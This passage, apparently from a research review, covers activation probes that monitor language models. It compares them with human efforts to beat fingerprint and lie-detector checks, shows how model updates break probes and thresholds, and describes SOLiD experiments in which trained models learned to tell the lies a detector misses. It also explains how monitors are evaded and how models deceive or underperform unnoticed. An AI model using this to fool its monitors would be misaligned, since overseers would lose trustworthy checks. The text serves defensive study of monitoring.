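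The detector identified 70.2% of the altered prints at a false positive rate of 2.1%. Software that rates image quality, which most fingerprint systems already include, identified 31.6% at the same false positive rate. Many altered prints produce clear images, and about 7% received the highest quality grade. Flagging a person only if at least six of their ten fingers looked altered lowered the false positive rate to 0.3% and caught 66.4% of the sets of prints with that many altered fingers.

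The detector did much worse on 254 altered prints from a second government agency, catching only 33.1% at the same false positive rate. Yoon and colleagues note that these images varied more in format and resolution. Another possible reason is that the altered and natural training prints came from different collections, so the classifier may have learned some incidental difference between the collections.

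Neural networks have since produced far better figures. Tabassi, Chugh and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Altered Fingerprints*, trained one on 4,815 altered prints from 270 people and an equal number of normal prints. It detected 99.24% of altered prints at a false positive rate of 2%. But some people contributed many altered prints, in one case 137, and the researchers describe dividing the data by image rather than by person. The test may therefore have included other prints of the same damaged fingers used in training. Giudice, Litrico and Battiato (2020), in *Single architecture and multiple task deep neural network for altered fingerprint analysis*, report 98.21% accuracy on a public dataset. Neither study's figure shows how well its network would work on prints from a second agency, where the 2012 detector lost more than half its recall.

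Signs of alteration are also only by-products, and a careful alteration leaves fewer of them. Yoon and colleagues' detector had most trouble with prints whose new pattern looked natural. The researchers knew of no earlier alteration detector, so the people in their database had probably been trying to defeat only a matcher. A database of known alterations also leaves out any that nobody noticed. The detector flagged three clear prints from a collection of supposedly natural ones, apparently by mistake, but on inspection they looked altered. A classifier trained to recognise evasion in a model's activations would have the same limitation, because researchers could train it only on evasions they had produced or discovered.

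### Lie detectors and uncooperative subjects

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and circulation while an examiner asks questions. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (Honts et al., 1994) tested 120 people. Of the 100 who were guilty of a staged offence, 80 had been taught a covert way to resist the test. About half of those 80 defeated it, and their countermeasures were hard to detect with the instruments or by observation.

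The concealed information test is designed to detect recognition rather than lying. The examiner presents several similar items, such as pieces of jewellery, including one that only someone involved in the crime would recognise as important. The score is the person's response to that item minus their average response to the others. In an experiment with 40 people, *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (1996) found that this test, too, was less accurate on those trained to resist it.

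Resistance affects some bodily signals more than others. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, describes two studies in which a covert mental strategy reduced the accuracy of the skin conductance measure but had no observed effect on the breathing measure. Early experiments had mixed results. According to *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (2019), one found no effect on skin responses, and in another some forms of resistance made people easier to detect.

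People can resist even lie detectors that measure the brain directly, which are comparable to monitors that read a model's activations instead of its text. In 2011, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues reported in *Lying in the scanner* that the accuracy of a brain-scan test fell from 100% to 33% when subjects covertly resisted it.

Covert resistance can also weaken tests based on brain waves. These tests usually measure the P300, a change in voltage at the scalp after a person sees something rare and meaningful. *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on 90 people in three equal groups: innocent, guilty of a mock theft, and guilty but using a covert mental strategy. The P300 separated guilty from innocent people with an AUROC of 0.82 when the guilty did not resist and 0.69 when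 they did.

Zheng and colleagues also recorded the brain's response to a verdict shown after each item, which told the subject whether the computer had judged the answer truthful. (For the critical item, the verdict was actually random.) This response gave an AUROC of 0.80 without resistance and 0.86 with it, a rise that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Under resistance, averaging all the measured responses gave 0.79, less than this response alone. The subjects' strategy targeted their recognition of items, and nobody had trained them to control their response to the verdict. With such training, that response might have been less reliable. Similarly, a held-out probe, one that developers never use in training, may keep working because training did not act on it, and could still fail if training did.

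The human experiment closest to those on models is a brain-scan study, *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019). Twenty people took a test three times: with nothing to hide, while concealing a number, and while concealing a number and using a covert mental strategy. The researchers tried classifiers that read seven brain regions chosen from the 2011 study and classifiers that read the whole brain. They also compared a classifier trained only on people who were not using the strategy with a new one trained on people who were. These correspond to a frozen probe and a refitted probe in work on models. The table gives the AUROC for telling concealers from people with nothing to hide.

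| What the classifier reads | No resistance | Resistance, frozen classifier | Resistance, refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity in each of seven regions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Detailed activity in the same regions | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Detailed activity in the whole brain | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Refitting restored the whole-brain classifier almost completely but did not help the classifiers limited to the seven regions. When Hsu and colleagues added randomly placed regions to the original seven, the refitted classifier's score rose gradually from 0.63 to 0.79. Evidence of concealment remained, but much of it lay outside the regions the original test used. The frozen whole-brain classifier's decline was not statistically significant, yet its recall at a 20% false positive rate dropped from 65% to 42%. All these differences are uncertain because the study had only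 20 people.

Measuring more of the brain's activity may not always stop people from beating a test. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020), a review for lawyers, describes a classifier that used patterns of brain activity to tell whether people recognised a face. It was right 83% of the time with cooperative subjects. In a later, similar study, subjects used a covert mental strategy that reduced accuracy to chance.

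Some researchers have tried to detect the resistance itself, as others did with altered fingerprints. In an improved version of the brain-wave test, people who resisted took longer to respond. According to the 2020 review, further training removed this delay, but the P300 still exposed more than 80% of the trained subjects, compared with over 90% normally. Hsu and colleagues note that the strategy in the 2011 scanning study was detectable in a part of the brain that the test did not use. They chose a purely mental strategy without that weakness, and concluded that methods for detecting such strategies still need to be developed.

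### Where models differ from people

These percentages can't predict how well activation monitors will work, because training can change a model far more than suspects can change themselves, but developers can also examine a model far more closely than anyone can examine a suspect.

The people in these experiments had to use the nervous system they already had, usually after brief instruction and with little reliable information about whether they were succeeding. Training, by contrast, changes the network itself. If developers include a probe's score in the quantity that training minimises, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, calculates how to change each weight slightly to lower the score, and repeats this over many steps. Even if the model only receives a reward or penalty after each reply, training can use thousands of flagged and unflagged replies. These differences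 strongly favour evasion by models, so the fact that half of Honts and colleagues' trained subjects beat the polygraph does not indicate how often a monitor would fail under such training.

A trained model may also show no sign of effort, which would help it evade a monitor. Resisting a test is an extra task for a person, so it can slow their responses. Once training has changed a model's weights, the model produces the altered activations as part of its normal computation, unlike any change it makes on request. A standard language model also does about the same amount of calculation for each token whatever the content, so a monitor has no comparable delay to measure.

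Unlike an examiner, who cannot stop a suspect from practising, a developer controls the model's training and can keep the monitor's scores out of it. This favours the defender, provided no other part of the training accidentally rewards activations that evade the monitor.

A model's developer also has much better measurements than someone testing a person. Brain-wave tests typically need several hundred presentations to separate a signal from noise. A brain scanner measures blood oxygen in cubes two or three millimetres wide, each containing a very large number of neurons, and Hsu and colleagues' whole-brain classifier read 26,452 such values. A developer can read 131,072 numbers for every token across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the same text produces almost exactly the same numbers each time. But even with complete access, the developer still has to find out which of those numbers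 indicate deception, and a probe fitted to the wrong ones can fail.

The defender also benefits from being able to copy the model. Yoon and colleagues had before-and-after fingerprint pairs only because some people were arrested repeatedly, but a developer who keeps the old weights can run any text through both versions of a model and compare the results. The developer can also restore a saved copy before each test, so that it retains nothing from earlier tests, whereas a person remembers being tested. However, ordinary training changes activations for harmless reasons, while a fingerprint normally keeps its pattern for life, so a changed activation is less suspicious than a changed fingerprint.

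Examiners who read human brains also have a more stable target than developers do. In the memory studies covered by the 2020 review, classifiers trained on some people's brain scans worked well on other people's, which suggests that different brains handle such memories in similar ways. Developers generally have to fit a separate probe to each model, and training may shift the relevant pattern even within one model. Such a shift would make evasion easier if the probe stays frozen.

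Refitting can correct for such movement, but only with correctly labelled examples. Hsu and colleagues knew who was concealing a number because they had assigned the task. A police examiner does not know whether a suspect is concealing something, and a developer often does not know whether a model is doing so in a given reply. The developer can at least train test models to hide a known fact, as Cooney and colleagues did, and produce thousands of labelled replies. This gives the developer an advantage over the examiner, although a probe fitted to those replies may still miss deception that arises in some other way.

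## How monitors go out of date without any pressure to evade, and how to diagnose a failure

Developers regularly compress, fine-tune and replace their models. A monitor fitted to the old version can fail on the new one even if nothing in the training rewarded evasion. Researchers who train a model against a monitor need to know how often this happens, because a monitor that fails in their experiment might have failed after any further training.

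### Which updates break a frozen probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted four kinds of linear probe to two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or unsafe requests among others that only sounded alarming. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and measured each probe's AUROC on the same test prompts before and after. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this made 2,520 comparisons.

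Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, did little damage. The median AUROC fell by about 0.006 or less, and no probe ended below 0.70, Duan's minimum for a usable monitor. Fine-tuning did far more damage, even though Duan used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Afterwards, AUROC had fallen by at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons and was below 0.70 in 14%. When Duan applied LoRA to an already quantised model, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 54% of comparisons. Fine-tuning probably does more damage because quantisation is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which seems to preserve its activations too, while fine-tuning is not.

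Some probes were much more fragile than others. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for requests that only sound alarming. The figure for personal information may be partly explained by one of the fine-tuning sets, which taught the models to remove such information from text. But probes for requests that only sound alarming stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning on safe refusals, so training on a behaviour does not always degrade the probe for it.

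AUROC also understated how much performance had dropped. For the high-stakes probes, it fell by a median of only 0.014, while recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of nearly 12 percentage points.

Large changes in activations do not always harm a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to predict text. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat version and a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, yet the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

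Geometry explains much of this, because a linear probe measures only the part of an activation that lies along its own direction. If the difference between two classes turns by an angle θ, a share cos θ of it still lies along the old direction, which is 87% for a turn of 30°. When the classes start well apart, losing 13% of the gap hardly affects their ranking. In the reasoning models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, slightly more than the rotation alone would predict.

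Tsatsos also considered models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, but left them out because their activations barely changed. The cosine similarity between each prompt's activations before and after training (1 means the same direction) was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the reasoning models. So reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a probe outdated, though other training runs may change activations more.

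Earlier in a model's development, probes can go out of date quickly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs tested. The models were small, and the probes read the content of a text, not signs of misuse. The type of probe also matters. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) studies probes that predict a model's benchmark results. One type, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final model. Another type's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions.

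Even an unchanged model gives slightly different activations when its operator runs it differently. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order can depend on how many texts a chip processes at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested probes that classified film reviews and text messages, comparing runs that differed in numerical precision or in the number of texts processed at once. Only 0.076% of verdicts on identical prompts changed between runs, but 2.8% changed when the probes read the twentieth generated token.

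Most of these changes came from differences in the text. Rounding had changed which of two nearly tied tokens the model chose, and the replies then diverged. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases with diverging text and about 0.15% of the others. Overall AUROC moved by at most 0.0005, so rounding cannot explain losses as large as those Duan measured. But anyone comparing two versions of a model should run both on the same stored text, because otherwise a difference in wording can look like a difference in activations.

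### When all the scores move together

Suppose a probe's scores, before the function σ is applied, follow a bell curve centered at +2 for harmful cases and another centered at −2 for harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor flags anything above 0. An update then lowers every score by 3, so harmful cases now score around −1 and harmless ones around −5.

| | Before the update | After, threshold still 0 | After, threshold moved to −3 |
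|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97.7% | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | below 0.0001% | 2.3% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The monitor now misses five out of six harmful cases, although the probe ranks cases exactly as well as before. A developer who checked only the AUROC would see no change, and one who watched for false alarms would see fewer of them. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores fully restores detection.

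*proxymate* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because it never alters which of two cases scores higher. Such a change therefore cannot repair a poor ranking. When Gao used more data to set a monitor's thresholds, recall still fell short of the required 80%, because the scores of good and bad cases overlapped too much.

Real updates produce shifts like the one in the example. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes for harmful prompts on 16 pairs of public models, each pair made up of an earlier and a later version. They set every threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the earlier model. On the later model, the false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18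 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's AUROC criteria.

The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, between the base version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and its chat version. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. If that average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations, 15% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because the scores of harmful prompts had risen too. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, scores fell and recall dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUROC went only from 0.978 to 0.973.

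These tests do not show how common such failures are. Eight of the 11 large changes occurred in an early set of nine tests, for which Shire and Kim had no written selection rule. Almost all of those tests compared a base model with its chat version, and they fed the chat models raw text without the formatting those models normally receive. Of the nine tests that Shire and Kim selected by a rule fixed in advance, three showed a large change.

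The repair is simple. A developer runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine early tests. The reset requires no harmful examples, but the prompts must resemble the monitor's real traffic, and the developer must protect them from tampering. It restores only the false positive rate. In the Mistral test with the largest rise, recall was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

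Developers can use the same stored prompts to check whether a repair is needed. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the average and spread of the prompts' scores. Across 156 combinations of test and layer, this check detected 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC detected 2%. The check also correctly indicated no such change in 90% of the remaining cases.

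### Realigning and refitting a probe

In many of Duan's tests, the update worsened the probe's ranking of examples, which a new threshold cannot fix. The most direct remedy is to refit the probe to the updated model, but this requires labelled examples. In 42 cases that Duan examined, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so in most of them the updated activations still contained the information the probe needed.

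Realignment does not need labels. The developer runs the same ordinary texts through the old and new models and fits a mathematical map that turns each new activation into something close to the old one. The monitor then applies this map to every activation before the frozen probe reads it. Duan tried this on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe version. Of these, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111.

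"Repaired" is a fairly lenient term here, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or end above 0.70. The typical result was much better. The probes for personal information started at a median AUROC of 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment. The probes got much worse when Duan instead fitted the map to mismatched pairs, matching the old activation of one text with the new activation of another, so the gains came from a real correspondence between the two models.

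Dingeto's probes, which had fallen to near chance during further training, recovered in the same way. The map was affine, meaning it multiplied each activation by a matrix and added a constant. Dingeto fitted it to about 7,000 pairs of activations, and it restored the probes in all nine cases, six of which moved a probe between two separately trained models. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost performance. The rest required stretching or mixing along 16 to 64 directions, so training had distorted the activation space as well as rotating it.

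Realignment does not reliably correct the threshold, however. Shire and Kim applied two kinds of map in 27 tests, including nine fine-tunes of their own. The ranking was good with or without a map, but the false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with the more flexible map, and in 13 with a rotation. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore set the threshold again on harmless prompts.

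A monitor can also be designed to depend less on one model's activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by the angles between its activation and those of several hundred fixed reference texts, or anchors. If u and v are the activations for a text and an anchor, the angle is arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)), where |u| is the length of u. Rotating the whole activation space changes the activations but not these angles. Probes trained on the angles from one model kept, on average, at least 85% of their AUROC above the chance level of 0.5 when used on another, independently trained model. At 85%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on its own model would have about 0.84 on another.

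These anchored probes also degraded less after model updates. Shire and Kim report that the standard probes in the same study lost 5 to 10 AUROC points on average after fine-tuning on refusals. But Bakker and Louizos found that an anchored probe can fail on a new model even when a probe trained on that model detects the property easily.

No map can restore information that training has removed from the activations. Dingeto produced this kind of failure using the tool described earlier, which translates activations into sentences, and a second network that rebuilds the activations from those sentences. Training a model to bring its activations closer to the rebuilt versions removed details that the rebuilt versions lacked. Newly fitted probes also failed, although the model predicted text as well as before.

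Ordinary training can have a milder form of the same effect. Dingeto trained a model with 160 million weights to keep certain words easy for a linear probe to read, then fine-tuned it on ordinary text without that requirement. Newly fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 before fine-tuning, 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000, close to the level of a model never trained with the requirement. This was a single run, and the information was easy to read only because of the added requirement, so naturally occurring signals may fade more slowly.

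### Probes that depend on the wording

An update can also make a probe fail by changing what the model writes. Suppose a model that deliberately underperforms on a test usually says so in its reasoning. A probe may learn to recognise that admission. If later training shortens the model's reasoning, for reasons unrelated to the monitor, and the admission disappears, the probe will stop detecting the underperformance even though it continues.

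*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how much probes for deliberate underperformance, flattery of the user and biased answers depend on such admissions. Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions or parts of the model's reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On those models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the tests with no tokens removed, and 0.51 for underperformance, compared with 0.89.

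The last figure is about as good as guessing, which directly challenges the hope that activations reveal what the text conceals. The specially trained models may differ from the originals in other ways, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of wording. But the filtering tests point to the same conclusion.

Probes for malicious requests can depend on individual words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing, when the researchers removed the most predictive words. Probes can also depend on format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that are meant to detect whether a model recognises a test, and finds that they respond overwhelmingly to the structured layout of standard benchmarks.

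A simple check is to train a second classifier on the text alone and measure how much better the probe does. Tsatsos did this with test prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe requests, such as killing a computer process, and unsafe ones, such as killing a person. The probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes therefore detected more than individual words, but they still responded partly to whether a request sounded harmful.

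### Five measurements that distinguish the causes

When a monitor raises fewer flags after training, the developer has to work out why. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can keep behaving badly without triggering a probe. In semantic evasion, the model shifts to outputs that the probe already misjudged before training. In representation evasion, the model's activations change so that the probe misses outputs it would have caught before training.

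To tell these apart, they run the same text through both versions of the model. If h₀(x) and h₁(x) are the original and trained models' activations for a text x, and s is the frozen probe's score, then

representation drift = s(h₁(x)) − s(h₀(x)), averaged over the texts.

In the worked example above, the drift is −3. If the probe already gives the original model's activations a low score, the text has changed to a kind the probe misses. If the probe scores the original model's activations high and the trained model's low, the change is in the activations.

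Three further measurements help to separate these cases from real improvement and from lost information. The full set is:

1. how often the trained model behaves badly, as judged by people or tests that do not use the probe;
2. the frozen probe's scores when the original model reads the trained model's outputs;
3. the frozen probe's scores on the trained model's own activations for those outputs;
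4. the scores of a held-out probe, which played no part in the training, on the same trained activations;
5. the accuracy of a refitted probe on labelled examples that it has not seen.

| What happened | Bad behaviour, judged independently | Frozen probe, original activations | Frozen probe, trained activations | Held-out probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rare | Few flags | Few flags | Few flags | Still detects stored bad examples |
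| Semantic evasion | Continues in another form | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it unless it has the same blind spot | Usually catches it if trained on the new form |
| Representation drift | Continues | Catches it | Misses it | May catch or miss it | Catches it |
| Lost information | Continues | Catches it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it |

The first measurement matters most because the two frozen-probe columns look the same for real improvement and semantic evasion. The independent judge must not share the probe's weaknesses. If both rely on the model admitting what it is doing, a model that stops admitting it will appear to have improved.

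When a model really improves, it produces few bad outputs on which to measure the monitor's recall. The developer can keep a collection of bad texts from before the training and run them through the new model. If the frozen probe still flags them, the monitor works and the low number of flags on new outputs reflects real improvement. If it doesn't, the model may have improved while the monitor went out of date, and the monitor would miss a later relapse.

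To fix semantic evasion, the developer needs to train the probe on new examples of the form of behaviour it missed, because neither a new threshold nor realignment supplies information missing from its original training data. For representation drift, the developer should first compare the frozen probe's AUROC on the two sets of activations. If the AUROC has hardly changed, a new threshold may be enough. If it has fallen, the probe needs realignment or refitting.

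Lost information is the hardest diagnosis to establish. A refitted linear probe may fail because it reads the wrong layer, because it had too few examples, or because the information is now in a form that no weighted sum of activations can extract. Before concluding that the information is gone, the developer should try other layers and more flexible probes. If a refitted probe succeeds, the developer should also compare it with a text-only classifier, because the probe may have learned only the wording of the new examples.

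A monitor's failure can have more than one cause. For example, training that penalises flagged behaviour can produce both semantic evasion and drift in a single run, so it helps to report all five measurements at several points during training.

### Why drift alone does not show evasion

Measuring drift doesn't by itself show representation evasion, which is a claim about why the probe stopped firing. The main tests by Duan and by Shire and Kim used only ordinary updates, with no monitor in the training, and these updates still caused enough drift to break probes or thresholds.

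Evasion might be recognisable from how the scores change. If training taught a model to hide bad behaviour, we would expect the scores of harmful cases to fall while those of harmless cases stayed the same. In the worked example, lowering only the harmful scores by 3 leaves harmful cases around −1 and harmless ones around −2, so AUROC drops from 0.998 to about 0.76. A new threshold no longer helps much, since even at a false positive rate of 10%, recall would be only about 39%.

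Ordinary fine-tuning can also shift a monitor's scores by different amounts for different cases. Duan measured falls in AUROC after harmless updates, and an equal shift in every score would have left AUROC unchanged. A selective drop in the scores of harmful cases is therefore consistent with evasion but doesn't establish it.

A better test is for the researchers to train a second copy of the model as a control, on the same task for the same number of steps, but without using the monitor's score in training. They measure drift in both copies on the same stored texts and repeat the comparison with several random seeds, because individual runs vary. Only drift beyond the control's is evidence that pressure from the monitor had an effect.

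The two copies may still come to behave differently, for instance if only one learns to cheat, and that difference could itself change the activations. Using the same texts for both reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Held-out probes can narrow the explanation further. If the probe used in training fails much more often than it does in the control run, while held-out probes do equally well in both runs, the change is probably specific to the training probe.

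## What happens when a lie detector helps to label the training data

None of the updates in the last section rewarded a model for evading its monitor, but training can do so when the monitor's flags influence which replies developers reward, even if the probe's score never enters the training calculation. Cundy and Gleave studied this indirect pressure in 2025.

People who compare a chatbot's replies can't always recognise a lie, and they may prefer a reassuring falsehood to an unwelcome truth, so preference learning can teach a model to deceive. Having experts check every reply would be expensive. A developer could instead train a probe on a few expert-checked replies, run it on the rest, and send only the flagged replies to experts, leaving the others to cheaper labellers. Cundy and Gleave call this SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). The probe only determines who judges a reply,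 whereas in some other methods its output determines which reply is preferred. But a lie that the probe misses still gets the best rating, so training might teach the model to tell exactly those lies.

### The data, the probe and the labels

The researchers used commercial language models to write DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each one gives an AI assistant some background facts, at least one of them sensitive, and a question from a user. It also includes a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave count a reply as deceptive only if it contradicts the background facts.

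Five percent of the conversations were kept for the final tests, and another 5% went to the probe, 2,925 to fit it and 325 to set its threshold. The remaining 58,500 were used for preference learning. The probe was linear and read the activations at the last token of a reply, in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.993, and it caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful replies. The main experiments varied recall by moving this probe's threshold. In SOLiD, the extra false positives at high recall only cost money, because an expert reviews each flagged reply and still prefers the truthful one.

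No human labellers took part. A fixed rule gave each reply a reward: +2 for a lie that the probe missed, +1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a missed lie then beats the truth in 73% of comparisons and a caught lie in 12%. (The paper's text gives 5% for caught lies, but its own formula gives 12%, as does *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study.)

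The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies to produce a reference model, then continued training with either DPO or GRPO. DPO used the fixed pairs of replies, which other models had written. For GRPO, the researchers fitted a reward model to the same pairs, and the model being trained wrote eight replies to each prompt, so only GRPO let it explore beyond the dataset. Afterwards, GPT-4o, which had agreed with human judgements in 91% of cases, judged whether the trained models' replies were deceptive.

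### Recall and exploration

Under GRPO, how often models lied depended heavily on the probe's recall. They lied in less than 25% of replies when recall was above about 80%, and in over 85% when it was below about 75%. The exact threshold is uncertain, since an appendix to the paper gives a figure nearer 60%.

DPO models changed more gradually. They lied in less than 25% of replies at realistic levels of recall, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports a maximum of 65% when the probe caught few lies. Their behaviour looks much like imitation of the labels. The labelling rule marks the lie as preferred in about 30% of pairs at 70% recall and about 24% at 80%, so a model that simply matched those proportions would lie at roughly the rates observed under DPO. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO may be largely unable to learn which lies the probe misses. Imitation cannot explain the GRPO results, because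 those models lied in more than 85% of replies even when the truthful reply was preferred in 70% of comparisons.

Exploration could plausibly explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because DPO also lacks a separate reward model. DPO generally performs somewhat worse than methods like GRPO at whatever developers train for, although Cundy and Gleave note that the gap is not usually this large. A developer who chooses DPO to keep a model honest may therefore give up some performance on other tasks.

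### When lying should pay

The rewards make it possible to calculate when a lie should be worth telling. Let r be the probe's recall, and suppose that it misses lies at random, so that no choice of words makes a lie safer. Then

expected reward of a lie = r × (−1) + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 − 3r.

A truthful answer always earns 1, so honesty earns more on average than lying whenever the recall, r, is above one third. At a recall of 70%, a lie would earn −0.1 on average.

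This calculation is idealised, because the chatbot never receives these rewards. They only set the probability that each response wins in the comparisons used to train the reward model. If the detector missed lies at random, the reward model could not distinguish missed lies from caught ones, and it would rank lies above truths only if lies won more than half of their comparisons. Lies win a share of 0.73(1 − r) + 0.12r, which exceeds one half when r is below about 38%. Adding a reward model therefore moves the break-even point only slightly. The table compares both calculations with the GRPO results.

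| Probe's recall during labelling | Average reward of a lie, if misses are random | Comparisons won by the lie | Replies in which the GRPO model lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.95 | 52% | about 85% |
| 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| 70% | −0.10 | 30% | over 85% |
| 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

At 35%, lies win slightly more than half of the comparisons, so widespread lying is unsurprising. At 57% and 70%, both calculations strongly favour honesty, but the models still lied almost all the time.

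The most likely explanation is that the probe's misses were predictable. Suppose that the probe catches 90% of one kind of lie, which makes up three quarters of all lies, and only 10% of the rest. Its overall recall is 70%, but a lie of the second kind earns an average reward of 2 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7, well above the reward for a truthful reply. GRPO favours the replies that score best, so the model can learn to tell only lies of the second kind. If a simulated monitor's errors were purely random, there would be no such pattern to learn. A biometric attacker exploits a similar weakness by picking the fake with the lowest detection rate.

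The trained models' scores support this explanation. Nearly all replies from the model in the second row scored below the threshold used in labelling, whereas the probe would have caught about 57% of that model's lies if misses had been random. This also makes it unlikely that the reward model merely overrated some lies for reasons unrelated to the probe.

Even at 95% recall, some of the probe's misses are predictable. A missed lie still earns a reward of 2, so the best strategy is still to tell the kind of lies that the probe misses. Honesty at high recall must therefore come at least partly from a failure to learn that strategy. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second reward model on the true rewards instead of the noisy comparisons. It recognised about 70% of missed lies when the probe's recall was 60%, about 55% at 70% recall, about 35% at 88%, and almost none at close to 100%.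 At high recall, the data contained too few missed lies for the reward model to learn how they differed from other responses.

Chatbots trained with this stronger reward model stayed honest only when the probe's recall was above about 75%, instead of 60%. More capable models may likewise learn a probe's weaknesses from fewer examples, which would raise the recall that developers need. The reward model's accuracy may not fully explain the deception, though. When the probe's recall fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the reward model recognised rose by a little over half, while deception rose from about 25% to about 90%. Deception could rise this sharply if training favours whichever kind of reply scores higher, because a small change in scores can reverse their order, but the study did not test this.

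### How KL regularisation affects honesty

Developers normally use KL regularisation to stop a model's language from deteriorating. Here it also helped keep models honest, because the reference model seldom lied. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that when the probe's recall was about 68%, raising the KL penalty's strength, β, from 0 to 0.5 cut deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At a recall of about 91%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave think models were honest in that case mainly because the reward model failed to learn from the few lies the probe missed. Under DPO, changing β had no significant effect.

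When the probe's recall was about 68% and β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were lies that the probe missed. When β was very small, the replies became repetitive and formulaic, which a developer could easily notice. At the default β of 0.1, the replies were varied and fluent, so fluent text is no evidence that a model has stayed honest.

The KL penalty holds a model near its reference whether or not the reference is honest. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the 2026 follow-up from FAR.AI, found that the final model tended to be more deceptive when the reference model was more deceptive, and when the reward model more strongly preferred undetected lies over honest replies. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the sizes of the two effects. Some of the groups were small, and the researchers analyzed completed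 runs, so the results do not prove that either factor caused the deception.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong regularisation is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of β. The follow-up is somewhat reassuring. It adjusted β automatically to hold the KL divergence near 0.15, which allows more change than the 0.075 reported for the final training run of Olmo 3, an open model. Runs with a fixed β gave very similar rates of undetected deception, even though their KL divergences differed widely.

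### Evasion through wording

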